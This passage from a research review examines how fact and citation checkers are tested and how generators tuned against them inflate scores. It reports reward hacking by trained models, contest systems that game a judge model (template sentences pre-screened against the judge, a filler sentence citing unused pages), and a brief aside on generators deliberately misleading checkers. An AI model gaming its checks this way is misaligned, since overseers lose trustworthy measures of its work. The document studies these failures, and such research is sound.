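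Tests that ask a checker to mark the exact words that are wrong also require a choice about how closely markings must match. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, scored one annotator's markings against the combined markings of the others. For the same markings, the average score was 0.07 if the boundaries had to match exactly, 0.57 if overlapping characters earned partial credit, and 0.75 if a marking only had to lie inside a longer one.

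### Planted errors and natural ones

Most tests, even those meant to be realistic, contain far more errors than real reports do. *CiteAudit* describes its test set as realistic because real references outnumber fabricated ones, but 41% of its 6,086 references are fabricated. Such a high rate makes a checker's flags look more reliable than they would be on real reports.

Researchers often test checkers on errors they created themselves. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* explains that nobody has marked which values in a real dataset are wrong, so nobody can measure what share of the wrong values a checker finds. In that study, the researchers planted seven types of error in materials data, and their combined checks found 81% of the errors. The checks found every error of unit or scale, but only 55% of the values that belonged to a similar material.

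An overall recall of 81% therefore depends on the mix of errors that the developers chose. If four fifths of the errors in actual use were values from a similar material and the rest were unit errors, the same checks would find 64% of them. Such a mix is plausible. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, found that an unsupported number was usually a real number in the wrong place, such as a result of the baseline method reported for the new one. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in papers, recommends weighting each type of error by its frequency in a random sample of real papers, but notes that nobody knows these frequencies.

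*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) directly compares how well a confidence score catches planted and natural errors. The score decides whether a system shows or withholds its answer to a question about a database. Venkat and Anjali planted eight types of error in correct answers, 60 of each. The score withheld all the answers with errors that code could detect, such as a table that doesn't exist, and 70% to 90% of those with errors that needed a model's judgement to detect, such as a wrong time period. But it withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the generator, GPT-5.1, had produced by itself. It also withheld 35.7% of the generator's correct answers, so it barely distinguished the wrong answers from the correct ones.

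The planted errors were easy to detect partly because they came from the list of failures the score was designed to catch, while GPT-5.1's own mistakes could be of any type. The figures for these natural errors are less certain because GPT-5.4 labelled the answers as right or wrong. When the team rebuilt and reran this labelling step, 132 of 1,430 labels changed.

Natural errors are generally harder to label correctly than planted ones, because somebody has to find them first, whereas whoever plants an error already knows where it is. Qian and colleagues, who built AtomCite, had people check the automatic labels in their tests. People disagreed with 7% of the sampled labels for planted errors, but with 65% and 37% of those for two groups of natural errors. The wrong labels also reversed the ranking of two checkers. One that read only a page's text seemed better than one that also looked at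 the image, because the text-only checker's false alarms coincided with wrong labels.

Some benchmarks induce models to make errors. Belikova and Rykov describe one that withholds the text a model needs to answer a question, so that the model makes something up. The errors are the model's own, but too many are of the type caused by missing text.

### A test on 1,161 real reviews

*HalluPeer* (2026) addresses both gaps, because its errors are natural and rare. The benchmark covers false statements that peer reviewers make about the paper they are reviewing. For example, one reviewer asked why the authors had set a threshold to 0.5, but the paper gives 0.2. Two experts compared 1,161 real reviews with the papers, without seeing any checker's output, and found errors in 20 (1.7%).

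| Checker | Reviews with errors flagged | Other reviews flagged | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 of 20 | 3 of 1,141 | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on planted errors | 20 of 20 | 252 of 1,141 | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 19 of 20 | 337 of 1,141 | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 of 20 | 376 of 1,141 | 5% |

In a test with planted errors in about half of the reviews, 87% of the trained checker's flags were right. That share fell to 7% on real errors, mostly because real errors are rare. If the checker had been as accurate as it was on the planted test, about 10% of its flags would have been right at the real frequency of errors. The rest of the fall came from the false positive rate, which rose from about 13% to 22%. Training on planted errors still helped, since the untrained model flagged more correct reviews and missed an error.

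Claude Opus 4.7 did far better, so a checker can be precise even when errors are rare. But with only 20 errors to find, its true recall could be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. The experts may also have missed errors, in which case some flags counted as false alarms were correct. This probably applies to few of the trained checker's flags, because people confirmed only 11 of the 200 they examined on human-written reviews. The table omits any errors that both the experts and the checkers missed, so the recall figures are probably too high.

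## What happens when the generator is adjusted to pass the check

Developers often use a checker's verdicts to change the generator's output as well as to measure it. The generator can rewrite the flagged sentences, as in RARR and CAMS. It can also write several drafts and keep the highest-scoring one, as GopherCite did with up to 64 drafts. Developers can also train the generator with the verdict as a reward, so that it produces more of what the checker accepts.

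All three methods favour any text the checker accepts, including text it accepts by mistake. In the earlier example, the checker flags 30 of the 50 unsupported sentences and misses 20. Suppose the generator rewrites each flagged sentence up to five times, stopping when it passes. For 15 of the 30, the source contains the right information and the generator corrects the sentence. For the other 15, the generator only changes the wording. If each new wording has an independent 40% chance of passing, the chance that a sentence passes within five attempts is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. The finished report then has about 35 unsupported sentences, and the checker flags about one of them, so the report has improved far less than its score has. Generating five drafts of a sentence and keeping one that passes would give the same 92%. This can happen without any intent to deceive, although a generator that deliberately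 misled its checker would be even harder to catch.

The score can also rise when the checker makes no mistakes. A generator can replace "50 stars" with "numerous stars", copy a sentence from the source, or leave out a claim that is hard to support. The result passes the "according to" test. Vague wording is an improvement if the precise claim was false, but the reader may have needed the number, and a test of support doesn't measure whether the output answers the question.

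### Entries to the CheckThat! contest

One task in the 2026 CheckThat! contest was to write fact-checking articles. For each of 1,158 claims, a system received the verdict of professional fact-checkers and the web pages they had used. The final score was the average of four automatic measures:

- **Agreement with the reference.** An entailment model compares the article with the one the fact-checkers published, three sentences at a time and in both directions.
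- **Citation recall.** This is the share of cited sentences that a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, judges the cited pages to support.
- **Citation precision.** This equals recall when every sentence cites one page, and can be lower when a sentence cites several.
- **Coverage.** This is the share of the supplied pages that the article cites at least once, whether or not they support anything.

| System (rank) | Agreement | Citation precision | Citation recall | Coverage | Average |
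|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider (1st) | 0.278 | 0.671 | 0.671 | 0.563 | 0.546 |
| UTS (2nd) | 0.341 | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.996 | 0.484 |
| DS@GT (3rd) | 0.295 | 0.240 | 0.276 | 0.902 | 0.428 |
| SourceMinds (8th) | 0.245 | 0.337 | 0.339 | 0.394 | 0.329 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.298 | 0.223 | 0.240 | 0.329 | 0.272 |

Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at CheckThat! 2026*, designed their articles to pass the contest's judge model. Their program copies one sentence from each page into a fixed frame, "According to [website], …", followed by the citation. Before using a sentence, the program runs the judge model with the contest's own prompt to check whether the page supports it. If the sentence fails, the program tries the next one, and it uses the first if they all fail. No model writes any of the prose. On validation data, the frame and the selection together raised the average score from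 0.496 to 0.524.

Adding the reviewer's name to the frame lowered citation precision and recall by 0.037. The judge was right to mark these sentences down, because the cited pages didn't say who had reviewed the claim, but it seems to have been wrong much more often. In the team's simplest version, each cited sentence was copied from the cited page, so a good checker should have accepted nearly all of them. The judge accepted 33.5% on the test set. The frame raised this to 36.4%, although the pages supported the copied sentences equally well without it. The templates also outscored articles written by larger language models in tests on 29 and 50 claims. Galat and Rizoiu stress that these findings are about the scoring, not the quality of the writing.

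The winning team, Outsider, had more than twice the citation precision of UTS but cited only 56% of the supplied pages. Galat and Rizoiu suspect that it left out citations the judge would have rejected, but they have not tested this. Leaving them out would raise a system's score under the contest's rules. Suppose an article cites ten pages once each and the judge accepts three of the citations. Precision and recall are 0.3, and coverage is 1. If the system removes the seven rejected citations, precision and recall rise to 1 and coverage falls to 0.3. The average of the four measures rises by 0.175, nearly three times the gap between first and second place. The seven sentences that lost their citations can stay in the article, because the contest judged only sentences with citations. ALCE avoids this loophole by giving an uncited sentence a citation recall of 0.

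Coverage accounts for 0.143 of the DS@GT system's 0.156 lead over the baseline. Truong and Tian (2026) explain in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* that their program adds a sentence that cites certain sources and says they "were consulted but could not be accessed". The program had withheld these pages from the writing model because they were empty or seemed irrelevant. The team acknowledges that the sentence is there to raise the automatic score and doesn't reflect any use of the pages.

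In a separate test on 200 claims, Truong and Tian replaced a plain prompt with one that included the fact-checkers' verdict. Citation precision rose from 0.051 to 0.210, while agreement with the professional reference article rose only from 0.298 to 0.311. No checker guided the change, so this isn't over-fitting to a checker, but it shows that citation scores can rise a lot while agreement barely changes. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of quality, since the copied sentences from UTS scored second highest on it.

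*SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (Hasan, Anik and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair loop. If a draft has fewer than three citations, cites only one page or leaves a substantial factual sentence uncited, the model that wrote the draft revises it. An entailment model then compares each uncited factual sentence with the three most similar passages and adds a citation if one of them scores above 0.5 for entailment. This stage also removes citations that a sentence can do without. As described, it would not correct a sentence whose only citation is to the wrong supplied page.

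The system's citation precision was 0.337, compared with 0.223 for the baseline. One entailment model repaired the citations and a different model judged them, so the system did not simply tune its citations to the judge. But the baseline used a different generator, and Hasan and colleagues did not test their system without the repairs, so the effect of the repairs is unknown. The system agreed with the reference less than the baseline did, possibly in part because it aimed for 250 to 450 words, while the professional articles averaged 2,105.

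### Training with the verdict as a reward

In a common training method, the model writes several answers to each question, a judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Any bias in the judge therefore shapes what the model learns. Leung and colleagues warn that citation judges with similar overall accuracy make different kinds of errors. A judge that rejects many supported citations could teach a generator to copy its sources closely, while a lenient one rewards unsupported claims. Nobody has to build a loophole into the task, either. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that any model asked to support a claim can produce a well-formed reference.

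Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, tested a reward based only on support. An answer earned 1 if a judge found no unsupported or contradicted sentences, and 0 otherwise. The team also tried rewarding completeness, measured with a list of points that a good answer to each question should cover. The table shows results for two small models on questions about supplied documents, with completeness scored from 0 to 1.

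| Reward | Qwen: fully supported answers | Qwen: completeness | Qwen: claims per answer | DeepSeek: fully supported answers | DeepSeek: completeness | DeepSeek: claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 45.7% | 0.65 | 9.7 | 39.8% | 0.65 | 16.4 |
| Support only | 85.5% | 0.46 | 4.6 | 78.1% | 0.47 | 7.6 |
| Completeness only | 27.1% | 0.88 | 28.5 | 19.3% | 0.88 | 27.3 |
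| Half support, half completeness | 63.7% | 0.75 | 14.0 | 77.4% | 0.75 | 17.1 |

With support as the only reward, both models made about half as many claims, which could explain much of the higher score. Before training, Qwen's answers averaged 9.7 claims, and 45.7% of them passed, meaning every claim was supported. If claims fail independently, that implies about 92% of its claims were supported. At the same accuracy, 69% of answers would pass with 4.6 claims, the average after training. Shorter answers alone would then account for more than half of the rise to 85.5%.

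A model can also add easy claims instead of dropping hard ones. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward for the share of its claims that web searches supported. That share rose from 45.0% to 69.7%, but another model preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. With an added reward for the number of supported claims, the share rose to 74.5% but the preference fell to 36.9%. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

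Citation rewards can also work well as part of a broader reward. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent with a reward based 50% on the points a report should cover, 20% on citations, 20% on format and 10% on the number of searches. For the citation part, a judge model scores whether each cited claim has support and whether its sources are relevant. An uncited sentence gets full marks if it needs no citation, so the agent could raise its citation score by replacing difficult claims with general remarks. It would then lose marks for content. Up to 12% of the citation reward depends on the number and spacing of the citations, which don't measure support.

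During this training, the agent's scores on an outside benchmark of scientific questions rose from 83.9% to 91.5% for citation precision, from 61.4% to 72.2% for citation recall, and from 78.4% to 86.4% for required content. The agent searched the live web in this test but only a local collection during training, so the improvement was not limited to the training conditions. Every run in the main comparisons included the citation reward, so they don't show how much it contributed. Training beyond about one pass through the 9,000 examples brought no benefit and could lower the scores. The agent continued to improve when given twice as many examples, which suggests that the problem was repetition rather than a flaw in the judge.

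### Testing with a different checker

Developers can keep one checker out of the feedback loop and use it only for testing. In the example at the start of this section, a second checker with 60% recall would find 21 of the 35 remaining errors if it failed independently of the first, and fewer if the two tended to miss the same errors.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this approach on medical and scientific answers without citations. A training judge rewarded a model for meeting a list of criteria. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the same answers, but its scores were not used in training. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the training judge's scores rose sharply while the panel's soon levelled off. Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly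 marked as met. On medical questions, the share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge.

The difference also appeared on an outside medical benchmark, where the model trained with the weak judge lost a quarter of its improvement later in training, while the one trained with the strong judge kept improving. The judges' mistakes resembled those of citation checkers. The judges accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, never stated the required point, or merely addressed the right topic.

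Chen and colleagues also used different models as the checker in training and in testing. The gain in supported claims held up with the second checker, although both checkers followed the same procedure. A checker also has to stay reliable over time. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* notes that a judge can get worse when it looks up references online, and reports a correction after judging its answers again.

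### Measuring completeness and asking people

A different support checker won't detect when an answer leaves out the difficult parts, so developers also need to measure completeness. Wang and colleagues' results are the clearest evidence for this. For the DeepSeek model, the combined reward produced almost as many fully supported answers as the support-only reward, with more than twice as many claims. For Qwen, support improved less than with the support-only reward, but both measures were still better than before training. However, the tests used the same judging instructions as the training, so a different judge might find smaller gains.

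Chen and colleagues dealt with irrelevant facts by adding a reward for answers that a judge preferred to those of the untrained model. With this addition, 68.1% of claims were supported, only slightly below the 69.7% achieved by rewarding support alone, and the preference rate in testing rose from 43.5% to 54.4%.

A check can also over-reward completeness. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the panel preferred the medical model trained with the strong judge to the untrained one on 85.8% of questions when it used the list of criteria, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the list. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the weight in the criteria was for including something, and little was for avoiding errors.

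There is less evidence from human raters. Chen and colleagues did no human validation because of the cost. Leung and colleagues report that GopherCite's checker also supplied a training reward. Human raters accepted most of GopherCite's answers, so a generator adjusted this way can satisfy both people and its checker.

Spot checks are especially useful where models disagree. In Leung and colleagues' benchmark, a person settled the cases where six labelling models disagreed. Individual models matched the person's decision on support in only 43% to 67% of these cases. A random sample is still needed to catch errors that all the models share.

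People can also notice faults that sentence-level checks would miss. According to Truong and Tian, QRAFT, an earlier system for writing fact-checking articles, beat several other systems on automatic measures, but professional fact-checkers still preferred articles written by people. Hasan and colleagues say the experts found that such systems presented relevant, correctly sourced facts but failed to connect them to the verdict.
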